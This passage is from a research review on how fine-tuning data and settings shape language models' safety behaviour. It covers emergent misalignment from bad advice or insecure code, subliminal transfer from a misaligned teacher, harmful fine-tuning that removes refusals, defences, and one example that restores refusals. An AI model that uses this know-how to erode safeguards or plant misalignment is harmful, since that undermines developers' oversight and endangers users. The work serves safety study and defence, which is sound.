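One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency the model acquired in pre-training. The pre-training text includes the words of reckless or malicious people, and the model learned to write as they do. When fine-tuned on bad financial advice, it can lower its loss by learning a rule that applies only to finance, or by writing more like such people on every subject. Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. Fine-tuning may also, or instead, partly overwrite the model's earlier safety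 training.

Evidence from inside the models fits the idea of a shared tendency. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features, which are directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Strengthening or weakening such features could make a safe model give misaligned answers or repair a misaligned one. The researchers found these features using bad financial advice, but suppressing them during training also reduced misalignment caused by data from other fields. At one setting, the reduction averaged 93% over six fields.

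Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for unrelated test prompts in much the same directions as those for the training prompts. Using 128 directions taken from the training prompts, they reconstructed the shifts for test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means an identical direction.

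However, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) crossed three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing, and found that misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may therefore do more harm when it gives financial advice than when it summarizes a medical text.

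If thousands of bad examples push the model in the same few directions, its behaviour can change a lot without depending much on any one example. None of these studies tested this by removing individual examples.

### Bad data over several epochs

Many experiments on emergent misalignment train models for only one epoch. Askin and colleagues report misalignment rates for three epochs, but for indirect training. They fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers to create a "teacher". The teacher then answered 240 harmless prompts five times each, and a judge model filtered out misaligned and incoherent answers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining answers. The student became misaligned even though its training data looked harmless, an effect known as subliminal learning.

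They also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token. The table shows the percentage of the students' answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over the four tasks used to train the teachers.

| Student and training method | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 31.9% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
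| Qwen3-14B, supervised | 25.1% | 30.5% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, on-policy distillation | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.2% |

With supervised training, the rates had levelled off by the second epoch. An epoch contained at most 1,200 answers, or 150 steps with a batch size of eight, so most of the change happened quickly. The rate took longer to level off with on-policy distillation.

The small differences between epochs aren't reliable. The table shows a rise of only 1.6 points from the first epoch to the third, but elsewhere the paper reports 29.8% for what seems to be the same supervised Llama setting after three epochs, which is 3.7 points below the table's figure. The plateau also may not hold for training directly on bad answers, since Askin and colleagues ran those experiments for a single epoch. They changed the source of the training answers in several ways, but always for the whole dataset.

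Training directly on bad answers can have quite different results if something suppresses misalignment at first. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, misalignment on a separate set of test prompts rose from 0% to 40% in one epoch. They then added a penalty to the loss whenever training pushed the 20 features in the harmful direction. A moderate penalty lowered misalignment to 21% and a very strong one to 2.8%, but the very strong penalty also left 12% of answers incoherent.

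With further epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the penalty at the 20th of the model's 32 layers. Misalignment returned even when they froze all the later layers, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the 20th layer's activations with those of the original model as the fine-tuned model wrote its answer. They searched that layer again and found other features that could steer misalignment, and penalizing these as well kept misalignment consistently lower. Longer training had apparently strengthened features that the first penalty did not cover.

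A low misalignment rate after one epoch may therefore not last if the training data still reward the behaviour. The experiment does not show whether the behaviour returned because of the whole dataset or mainly because of a few examples that the model had not yet fitted.

### Learning rate

Some studies find safety quite sensitive to the learning rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless-looking examples selected from Dolly. It reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5\times10^{-5}$, and suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution. With 100 examples, harmfulness also tended to peak at batch sizes of 10 to 20. But increasing the batch size from 10 to 20 cuts the number of steps per epoch from ten to five, so the effect of batch size is hard to separate from that of training length.

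Hawkins and colleagues compared LoRA scaling factors of 2 and 8 over one epoch, with the other settings unchanged. LoRA multiplies its added matrices by this factor, so a larger factor makes each update change the model more, much as a higher learning rate does. The table shows compliance with harmful requests in English, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Before | English data, factor 2 | English data, factor 8 | Hindi data, factor 2 | Hindi data, factor 8 |
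|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% | 36.5% |

The larger factor did more damage to Gemma and Llama. With English data, Gemma's compliance rose by 35.3 points at the larger factor and 13.9 points at the smaller one. Qwen's compliance fell in every case, and with English data it fell slightly less at the larger factor, so a larger effective step does not always change safety behaviour more.

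The learning rate can also determine whether a defence works. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data and tested two defences that rely on additional safety data. Both worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful answers rose rapidly outside it. Yang and colleagues' own defence, which penalizes weight changes in directions they consider unsafe, worked over a wider range.

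Their measurements also suggest that safety depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, as well as on the size of the steps. The learning rate scales the steps, but the training data largely determine their direction. They took the difference in weights between versions of a model with and without safety training as one direction, and the change produced by harmful fine-tuning as another. They then moved the weights along each direction until safety broke down. Llama-2's weights could move about 13 times as far along the first direction as along the second. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and about 67 for Gemma-2.

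Hawkins and colleagues found a similar mismatch between internal change and behaviour. They measured how far fine-tuning shifted the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In five of the six models, fine-tuning on English data shifted this direction the most, yet the English-tuned models often stayed closest to their original compliance rate.

In the subliminal experiments, by contrast, the learning rate mattered little over a thirtyfold range. Askin and colleagues tried six rates from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and describe the results as largely robust between $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$. They give detailed figures only for the best rate in each setting, so they could have left smaller differences within that range unreported.

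The two sets of findings may be compatible, because these students trained for three epochs, by which time misalignment had levelled off. Suppose misalignment approaches a ceiling of 35%, and each epoch closes half of the remaining gap at a low learning rate and 90% of it at a high one. After one epoch, misalignment is 17.5% at the low rate and 31.5% at the high rate. After five epochs, it is 33.9% and 35.0%. A study with short runs would then find that the learning rate has a strong effect, and a study with long runs would find almost none. Training length does not explain everything, since a learning rate that is too high can also ruin the model's output, and the studies used different data and measures.

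Changing the learning rate within a run might also help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to a safe model's answers. At the start of training, that limit has no effect on the gradient, so the first few steps could break the model's safety behaviour. The experimenters therefore used warmup, starting with a low learning rate and raising it over the first ten steps. Their reasoning applies to this method and doesn't show that warmup protects a model in ordinary fine-tuning.

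### Steps, learning rate or training loss?

The number of training steps predicts little about how often a model gives harmful answers when the amount of data changes with it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 500 to 2,500 examples, keeping the share of harmful examples at a tenth and the number of epochs at ten. With batches of eight, this meant about 625 to 3,125 steps. Without any defence, the share of harmful answers was 12.4% for both the smallest and the largest dataset, and between 14.8% and 17.6% for the sizes in between. The study did not compare datasets that differed by a single example.

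Training loss predicts misalignment better, at least when the data stay the same. In most combinations of model and bad dataset that Zhang and colleagues tried, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell, so a fall in loss from 2 to 1 would add about as much misalignment as a fall from 1 to 0.5. In some cases, such as Phi-4 trained on risky financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

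Zhang and colleagues also looked for a learning-rate schedule that would let a model fit the bad data while becoming less broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, lowering the learning rate smoothly in some runs and restarting it or cycling it up and down in others. Warmup lasted 5, 30 or 80 of about 300 steps. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

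No training schedule clearly reduced misalignment while fitting the data equally well. The largest apparent advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100, on a test with 24 questions. It shrank to about 4 points or less on tests with at least 200 questions, so most of it probably came from having too few questions. The example training curves come from runs at only two learning rates, $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, so very different rates might behave differently.

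Training loss predicted misalignment better on questions that probe for harmful conduct than on everyday questions. Across these runs, its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 harmful-conduct questions, accounting for about 71% of the variation, and 0.51 on the 200 everyday questions, accounting for about 26%.

Training loss is also a poor guide to safety when the data or the training objective changes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. Both versions caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The same loss would therefore imply a different level of safety depending on whether the model was trained on good or bad answers. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, the moderate penalty roughly halved misalignment, while the final loss on the financial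 data rose only modestly.

For a fixed dataset and training method, achieved training loss predicts changes in safety behaviour better than the number of steps or the learning rate does. It reflects how much the model has learned from the data, whether through more steps or a higher learning rate, both of which usually lower the loss. The direct evidence for this is strongest for narrowly bad data. The ranking is less certain for ordinary data, because Fraser and colleagues varied neither the learning rate nor the schedule, and Hawkins and colleagues did not compare runs by their training loss.

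### Constant behaviour, changing dependence

Even if training loss perfectly predicted safety behaviour, it would not show how much that behaviour depends on individual examples. Suppose a model's refusal rate is 60% after one epoch and still 60% after ten. If one particular exchange had been left out of the training data, the rate would also have been 60% after one epoch, but 50% after ten. The effect of that exchange on the refusal rate has therefore grown from zero to ten percentage points, even though the rate itself is unchanged.

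Longer fine-tuning could plausibly make a model's values depend more on individual training examples. After the model learns what its examples have in common, it can lower the training loss further by memorizing details specific to each one. Researchers would have to repeat paired runs, with and without the same examples, at several training lengths to find out whether this memorization also changes the model's answers to other harmful requests.

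## Is one example's effect larger than the randomness of training?

Suppose a developer makes such a pair of runs, with and without exchange 412, and the two models respond differently to 80 of 1,000 harmful test prompts. The content of exchange 412 may have caused the difference, but removing any exchange slightly alters an update, and later updates can magnify that change until many responses differ, regardless of the exchange's content. The developer has to separate the effect of the content from the effect of disturbing the run, and then check that the content effect is larger than the variation between seeds.

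### One replaced row in pre-training

Speck and Shepard's 32 pre-training runs make both comparisons possible. The four runs with each seed differed only in one row of text. Each run trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for nearly ten hours on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. In three of the four, a new row of 1,024 tokens replaced the original at step 200 of 9,536, just as the learning rate reached its peak. The new row included a 194-token passage that differed between the three runs. In one, it told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the Beatles' drummer. In another, it described an invented Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and in the third it was a string of random keyboard characters. The fourth run, the twin, kept the original row.

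The models learned the stories from a single exposure. Fifty steps later, models trained on the invented story had a loss on it 0.039 nats per token lower than models trained on the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and 0.039 nats means that the model gave each token about 4% more probability.) Models trained on the true story had an advantage of 0.044 nats per token on that story. Both advantages appeared with all eight seeds.

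By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either advantage. For the invented story, this suggests that the effect had faded, because the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.025 nats. The result for the true story is much less informative, because the smallest difference the experiment could detect with the same reliability was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the original effect. The full advantage could have persisted undetected.

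### Distance and barrier

While the stories' effect on predictions faded, the weights kept moving apart. Fifty steps after one row out of about 2.4 million was replaced, the distance between a run and its twin was under 1% of the distance between runs with different seeds. It rose to 41% by the midpoint of training and 44.1% by the end.

Two models can have very different weights and still do much the same thing. Speck and Shepard therefore also measured the loss barrier between finished models. They blended the weights of two models, $w$ and $w'$, in 21 evenly spaced proportions and computed each blend's loss $F$ on held-out text. The barrier is

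$$\max_{0\le a\le 1}\left[F(aw+(1-a)w') - aF(w) - (1-a)F(w')\right]$$

or the most by which any blend does worse than the weighted average of the two originals. If both models have a loss of 3.2 and the worst blend has a loss of 3.35, the barrier is 0.15. A barrier near zero means that the models lie in the same valley of the loss surface. Between separate valleys, the blends predict text badly.

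The barrier between a run and its twin averaged 0.148, which is 3.0% of the 4.93 between twins with different seeds. Replacing the row shifted the model within its valley, but changing the seed moved it to a different one.

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. A network can compute the same function with its internal units in a different order, which inflates the distance between seeds and makes 44.1% a lower bound. The barrier between seeds, however, may be close to its maximum, because the worst blends already had a loss of about 8.1. A low barrier also doesn't guarantee that two models answer every prompt alike.

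The row's content hardly affected these measures. The random characters moved the weights as far as the two stories did, to within about 2%. The barriers for the true and invented stories differed by 0.007, well below the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect, 0.032. Most of the movement in the weights therefore did not depend on the row's content.

Speck and Shepard did not measure refusals or anything else resembling a value, and they tested only a single early exposure in pre-training. In the developer's three-epoch run of 300 steps, every exchange appears again within the last 100 steps. The measurement fifty steps after the replacement may therefore be a better guide to fine-tuning than the one at the end of pre-training. However, fine-tuning usually has a lower learning rate, so each exposure changes the model less.

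### Tiny disturbances and changed answers

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made a small change to the weights of one of two identical image classifiers, then trained both on the same batches in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight by an amount well below the numerical noise of ordinary hardware was enough to send the classifiers into different valleys. Small changes made after 0.5% of training had much less effect, and by the halfway point only very large changes produced a barrier.

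Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, unlike the worst case for non-convex losses. A longer warmup made training more stable. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether larger batches also helped.

Language models can change many of their answers while their average performance stays the same. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million parameters, changed a copy's weights by one part in 100,000, and continued training both on the same batches. When they made the change at step 2,000, the two models later disagreed on 28 of 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Both answered 56.0% correctly. PIQA offers two answers per question, so each model must have been right on 14 of the 28. When they made the change at step 4,000, the two models gave the same answers.

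Near-ties between tokens explain this, just as they explain how a tiny change in loss can reverse a refusal. If the highest-scoring token leads the next by $\mu$, it stays in the lead as long as every token's score changes by less than $\mu/2$. A small disturbance can therefore change which token scores highest in many near-ties while barely affecting the average loss. In longer answers, one changed token also alters the context for everything after it. Only 0.8% of the generated texts were still identical 200 steps after the disturbance at step 2,000.

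The learning rate accounts for much of the difference between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Across ten points in the run, it had a correlation of 0.984 with how far apart the two models' updates ended up. The rate was falling for most of the run, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the stage of training. Still, the result suggests that a higher learning rate in fine-tuning could make answers more sensitive to any change in the data, even an irrelevant one.

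The effect was much smaller when Liu and colleagues continued the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a larger model, at a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, which is also common in fine-tuning. On average, their disturbances changed 2.3% of next-token predictions and at most about 1.5% of the answers on any benchmark. In a further test with a different optimizer, a one-off disturbance at step 1,000 changed at most 1.9% of predictions, while training on a different stream of data, the kind of variation that comes with a new seed, changed 8.7%.

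### Does pre-training make fine-tuning more stable?

Fine-tuning skips the chaotic opening phase because it starts from trained weights. Kwok and colleagues found it generally far more stable than training from scratch. When they fine-tuned two copies of a fully pre-trained image classifier on new images, there was virtually no barrier between the copies, even after a disturbance about 1% the size of the network's initial weights. The copies ended about 40 apart, and a disturbance a thousand times smaller led to almost the same distance. As with the random characters in the GPT-2 experiment, we can infer little about what caused the distance between the weights from its size.

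The results for language models were less consistent. The version of BERT, an older language model, with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two of five tasks. Longer pre-training also made OLMo-1B less stable during fine-tuning on school mathematics. Each of these results is an average of only two runs. Disturbing either model early in fine-tuning led to higher barriers than disturbing it later, so replacing an exchange in the first batch may disturb a run more than replacing one near the end.

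Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They pre-trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pre-training, the more the noise worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and higher rates strengthened this effect.

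They explain this using a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. With $d$ inputs and noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ in the weights, learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ changes the noisy network's expected loss by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning the feature lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which raises the loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, further pre-training increases the noisy network's loss.

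The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2–3% lower on several tests than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not see this drop in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their experiments measured how much performance changes with longer pre-training, but did not vary individual examples. If a heavily pre-trained model is more sensitive to every change in its weights, one exchange could affect its behaviour more. But the other 999 exchanges and the random seed would also have larger effects, so the effect of that one exchange might be no easier to detect.

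### Separating content from disturbance

The developer can measure how much disturbance contributes by training more models, each with a different unrelated exchange in place of exchange 412, at the same position in the same batches. If these models also differ from one another on about 80 prompts, the original count of 80 is not evidence that exchange 412 mattered.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 40 refusals became answers and 40 answers became refusals, the refusal rate is unchanged. If 60 refusals became answers and 20 answers became refusals, the rate has fallen by four points. Even that could be chance in a single pair of runs, because one disturbance can change the responses to many similar prompts at once. Over many seeds, random shifts should average out, while an effect of the example's content should recur in the same direction.

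Speck and Shepard's results show why a control should differ from the tested example only in the content at issue. At the end of training, models that had seen one of the passages differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen, in the same direction with all eight seeds. Someone comparing the models only with their twins could have mistaken this for learning. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift shared by all the runs with a replaced row. The 830 tokens around the passage, which were the same in all those runs, may also have contributed, since a purely random disturbance should not favour one direction. The two stories came close to being good controls for each other, as they had similar style and structure, and each changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2% of its length.

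*f-INE* also defines influence in a way that requires many training runs. It measures an example's influence by how well one can distinguish models trained with the example from models trained without it, given the variation within each group.

Earlier work found that single-example effects are often unreliable. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out effects between runs that differed in their starting weights, data order or batch size. The average correlations were all below 0.15. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominated the estimated effects. On two image datasets, there was less noise when only the composition of the batches varied. Fine-tuning is closer to this case, because every run starts from the same pre-trained weights.

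Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise more directly by training models on random subsets of a dataset and dividing the variance between seeds by the variance between subsets. The ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a language-understanding task.

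Even 0.19 leaves a single example hard to detect. Suppose each subset is a random half of $n$ examples, and the examples have independent effects of typical size $b$, some positive and some negative. The variance between subsets is then about $nb^2/4$, so the standard deviation between seeds is

$$\frac{b}{2}\sqrt{0.19\,n}$$

For 1,000 examples, this is about seven times the effect of a typical example. An unusually influential example could still stand out.

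### How many runs would it take?

The experiment by Fraser and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much safety behaviour varies between seeds. In the most variable case, the harmfulness scores of five models spanned a range of 0.09. The range of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.33 standard deviations, so the standard deviation $s$ is about 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of size $\Delta$, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no shift. With independent runs, each arm (with and without the example) needs about

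$$N = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. For a shift of one percentage point, this is about 235 runs per arm, or 470 in total.

The figure is rough because its standard deviation comes from only five runs, which had the widest spread that Fraser and colleagues saw. If the true standard deviation were half as large, 59 runs per arm would be enough. Sampling more answers from each model would help only a little, because with 440 prompts, sampling can account for at most about a quarter of the variance. Only more training runs can average out the rest.

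Pairing runs by seed and data order can considerably reduce the number of runs needed. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2(1-\rho)s^2$, and the number of runs needed per arm falls from $N$ to $(1-\rho)N$.

| Shift to detect | Unpaired runs per arm | Paired, correlation 0.5 | Paired, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 940 | 470 | 94 |
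| 1 point | 235 | 118 | 24 |
| 2 points | 59 | 29 | 6 |

The formula gives slightly too few runs when the numbers are this small, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation.

Pairing helps only if the two runs are still similar when the researcher compares them. In the GPT-2 experiment, the barriers for the true and invented stories had a within-seed correlation near zero, so pairing helped almost not at all on that measure. Refusal rates might correlate better, because a barrier already measures the difference from the twin and the paired runs did end in the same valley.

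The correlation between paired runs is likely to be highest when training is short, the learning rate is low and the runs first differ near the end. If an exchange appears only in the last batch, removing it affects no later training steps. Longer training or a higher learning rate lets paired runs diverge more, so a researcher may need more runs to measure an exchange's effect, even if the effect is the same size. The runs also need deterministic computation and, with LoRA, the same starting values, or they will begin to diverge before they reach the exchange.

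The number of runs needed also depends on the behaviour. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data or training changes tested, and one more run invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Yet the model reasoned entirely in Greek with every seed, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Detecting a shift in behaviours this stable would take far fewer runs.

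Testing every exchange this way is impractical. With one shared set of runs on the full data, 1,000 separate removals would take about 235,000 unpaired runs, or 24,000 paired runs at a correlation of 0.9. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the tests would also flag about 50 exchanges even if none had any effect. Changing a group of exchanges together takes far fewer runs if their effects add up. If the group shifts the score by ten points, about four unpaired runs per arm are enough.

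## How few examples can create or reverse a safety behaviour?

Several research groups have tested examples in groups instead of one by one, varying the number or share of one kind in the training data and measuring how the model's safety behaviour changes. In some experiments, misalignment appeared only when most of the data was bad, while in others a single example restored a model's refusals.

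### How much bad data does misalignment take?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the share that were incorrect. With subtly wrong health advice, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75%, and even then the misalignment was mild.

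The model had already started to change when only 5% of the data was bad, although its misalignment score was still zero. The researchers tracked an internal feature that is most active on text by morally dubious characters and that makes GPT-4o misaligned when strengthened. Its activity had risen substantially by that point.

A threshold can also depend on the test prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one epoch on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, with at least three seeds per mixture. They asked the models eight standard questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code data.

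| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, with instruction | GPT-4.1, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

With the instruction, even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment, and for GPT-4o most of the effect had appeared by 20%. Without it, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. A developer who asked only the standard questions would wrongly conclude that almost any amount of insecure code has little effect on GPT-4o's alignment.

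Average misalignment rose steadily with the share of bad data, but misalignment on some individual questions did not. On some, it appeared abruptly beyond a certain share. On others, such as one that offers the model a wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals for the peak and trough did not overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be noise. Adding more bad examples can therefore make a model's answer to a particular question safer.

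Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples for one epoch, using five mixtures of correct and incorrect data and three seeds. Their graphs show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal data was incorrect, and they show none for code. But in the text they call the effect of 10–25% incorrect data insignificant in one place and report a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers in another, so the paper is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

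Reading the data is not a reliable way to predict the outcome either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test whose datasets include real training data with 10%, 25% or 50% bad examples mixed in. Leading models asked directly whether fine-tuning would cause a given kind of misbehaviour scored 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A purpose-built forecaster scored 0.80.

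### Number or share?

In a dataset of fixed size, the number of bad examples and their share rise together. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used only bad examples, so they could change the number while the share stayed at 100%. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with 12 runs for each version of the data. After training on the full dataset, about 45% of the model's test answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate, and training on a random 5%, or 295 examples, made it slightly higher.

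Wang and colleagues' 5% mixtures contained almost the same number of bad examples, 300, but produced no measurable misalignment. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and tests differ, but the most likely explanation is that the other 5,700 answers, all correct, counteracted the bad ones. If so, the share of bad examples matters more than their number, as in the bound for strongly convex losses.

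The number of examples that creates or reverses a safety behaviour in one model may not do so in another. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models.

### Reversing misalignment with good data

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps with batches of four (140 examples, although the paper says 120), misalignment had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The health advice mostly suppressed the broad misalignment, but the model retrained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained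 on secure code.

Part of such a rapid recovery may have nothing to do with values. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and misalignment dropped sharply within the first 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

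Standard tests can also miss incomplete recovery. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless exchanges. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with none for the original model. Each run lasted one epoch, so more good data also meant more training steps.

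### One example that restores refusals

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful exchanges, after which the models complied with nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained each model on one more exchange, in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant briefly refuses. They used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and trained for ten epochs, which is ten steps with one example. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

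| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Using 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100 made almost no difference, and one safety example still brought the rates down to 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. In models that had also learned a useful task, such as writing database queries, performance on that task barely changed. GPT-4.1 recovered too, but with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

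An algorithm picked the safety example from 256 candidates to find one that would bring back the original model's responses to harmful requests while preserving the new task. The experiment therefore shows that one example selected this way can be enough, but not that any example would be.

Even so, the result depended little on which example the researchers used. They repeated the test with examples from three public datasets and examples written by four different models. The final rates were 0–0.9% for Llama-3.1, 14.1–19.6% for Mistral and 9.8–11.7% for Qwen. The seven examples may be less varied than they seem, though, because the refusals listed as written by Mistral and Qwen match two from the public datasets word for word. Either the list contains an error or some of the tests were near-repeats.

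The subject of the example made more difference. In Llama-2-7B, harmful fine-tuning had raised the failure rate to 95.2%. Training on a refusal of a general request for help with something harmful lowered it to between 0% and 0.3%, but training on a refusal to write malware lowered it only to 16.4%. Every refusal tested therefore reduced the failure rate by at least 78.8 points, and the results differed by at most 16.4 points depending on which refusal was used.

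### Why so little data can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the direction in which a safety example moves the weights. They decomposed the gradient of one example, layer by layer, into separate directions. The 20 strongest contained between 86% and 95% of its squared length, depending on the model. They then compared these directions with those of the average gradient over all 256 candidates:

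$$\phi = \frac{\|U^{\mathsf T}\bar U\|_F^2}{\min(\mathrm{rank}\,U,\ \mathrm{rank}\,\bar U)}$$

Here the columns of $U$ are the directions for the single example and those of $\bar U$ are the directions for the average. The measure is 1 if one set of directions lies within the other and 0 if they have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 for three general refusals in four models. If different refusals push the weights in nearly the same directions, one can replace another. But the measure ignores how far each example pushes the weights, so it cannot show that their effects are equal.

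They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the loss, the number of steps needed to fit the safety example doesn't depend on the size of the model. This is consistent with their finding that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. But the theorem covers only the loss on the training example, so it doesn't explain why the model also starts refusing hundreds of other requests.

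A likely reason is that the model never lost the ability to recognize harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 50 safety examples restored safety after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Without any further training, adding a fixed prefix to one fine-tuned Llama model cut its failure rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one setting and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The prefix contained no safety knowledge, so the model must have kept what it needed to refuse. A single example may then only need to reconnect recognizing a harmful request with refusing it.

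### Depending on a kind of example

A model's behaviour can depend on whether its training data contain at least one example of a certain kind, but hardly at all on which example it is. In the one-example experiment, leaving out the safety example would have left Llama-3.1 failing to refuse 95.5% of harmful requests, while replacing it with one written by another model changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A researcher has to compare the effects of removing an example and replacing it with another of the same kind to tell whether the model depends on that particular example or only on the kind.

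With more than one example of a kind, the effect of removing one depends on how many others there are. In a made-up case, a developer's fine-tuning data would wipe out a model's refusals if they contained no refusals themselves. With $k$ refusals in the data, the model's refusal rate after three epochs is

$$R(k) = \frac{90\%}{1+e^{10-k}}$$

With 200 refusals in the data, the refusal rate is 90%, and removing one has no measurable effect. With three, the rate is about 0.1%, and removing one changes almost nothing. With ten, the rate is 45%, and removing any one lowers it to 24%. Near the threshold, the model's behaviour depends heavily on each of the ten refusals, but replacing one with a different refusal would leave the rate at 45%.

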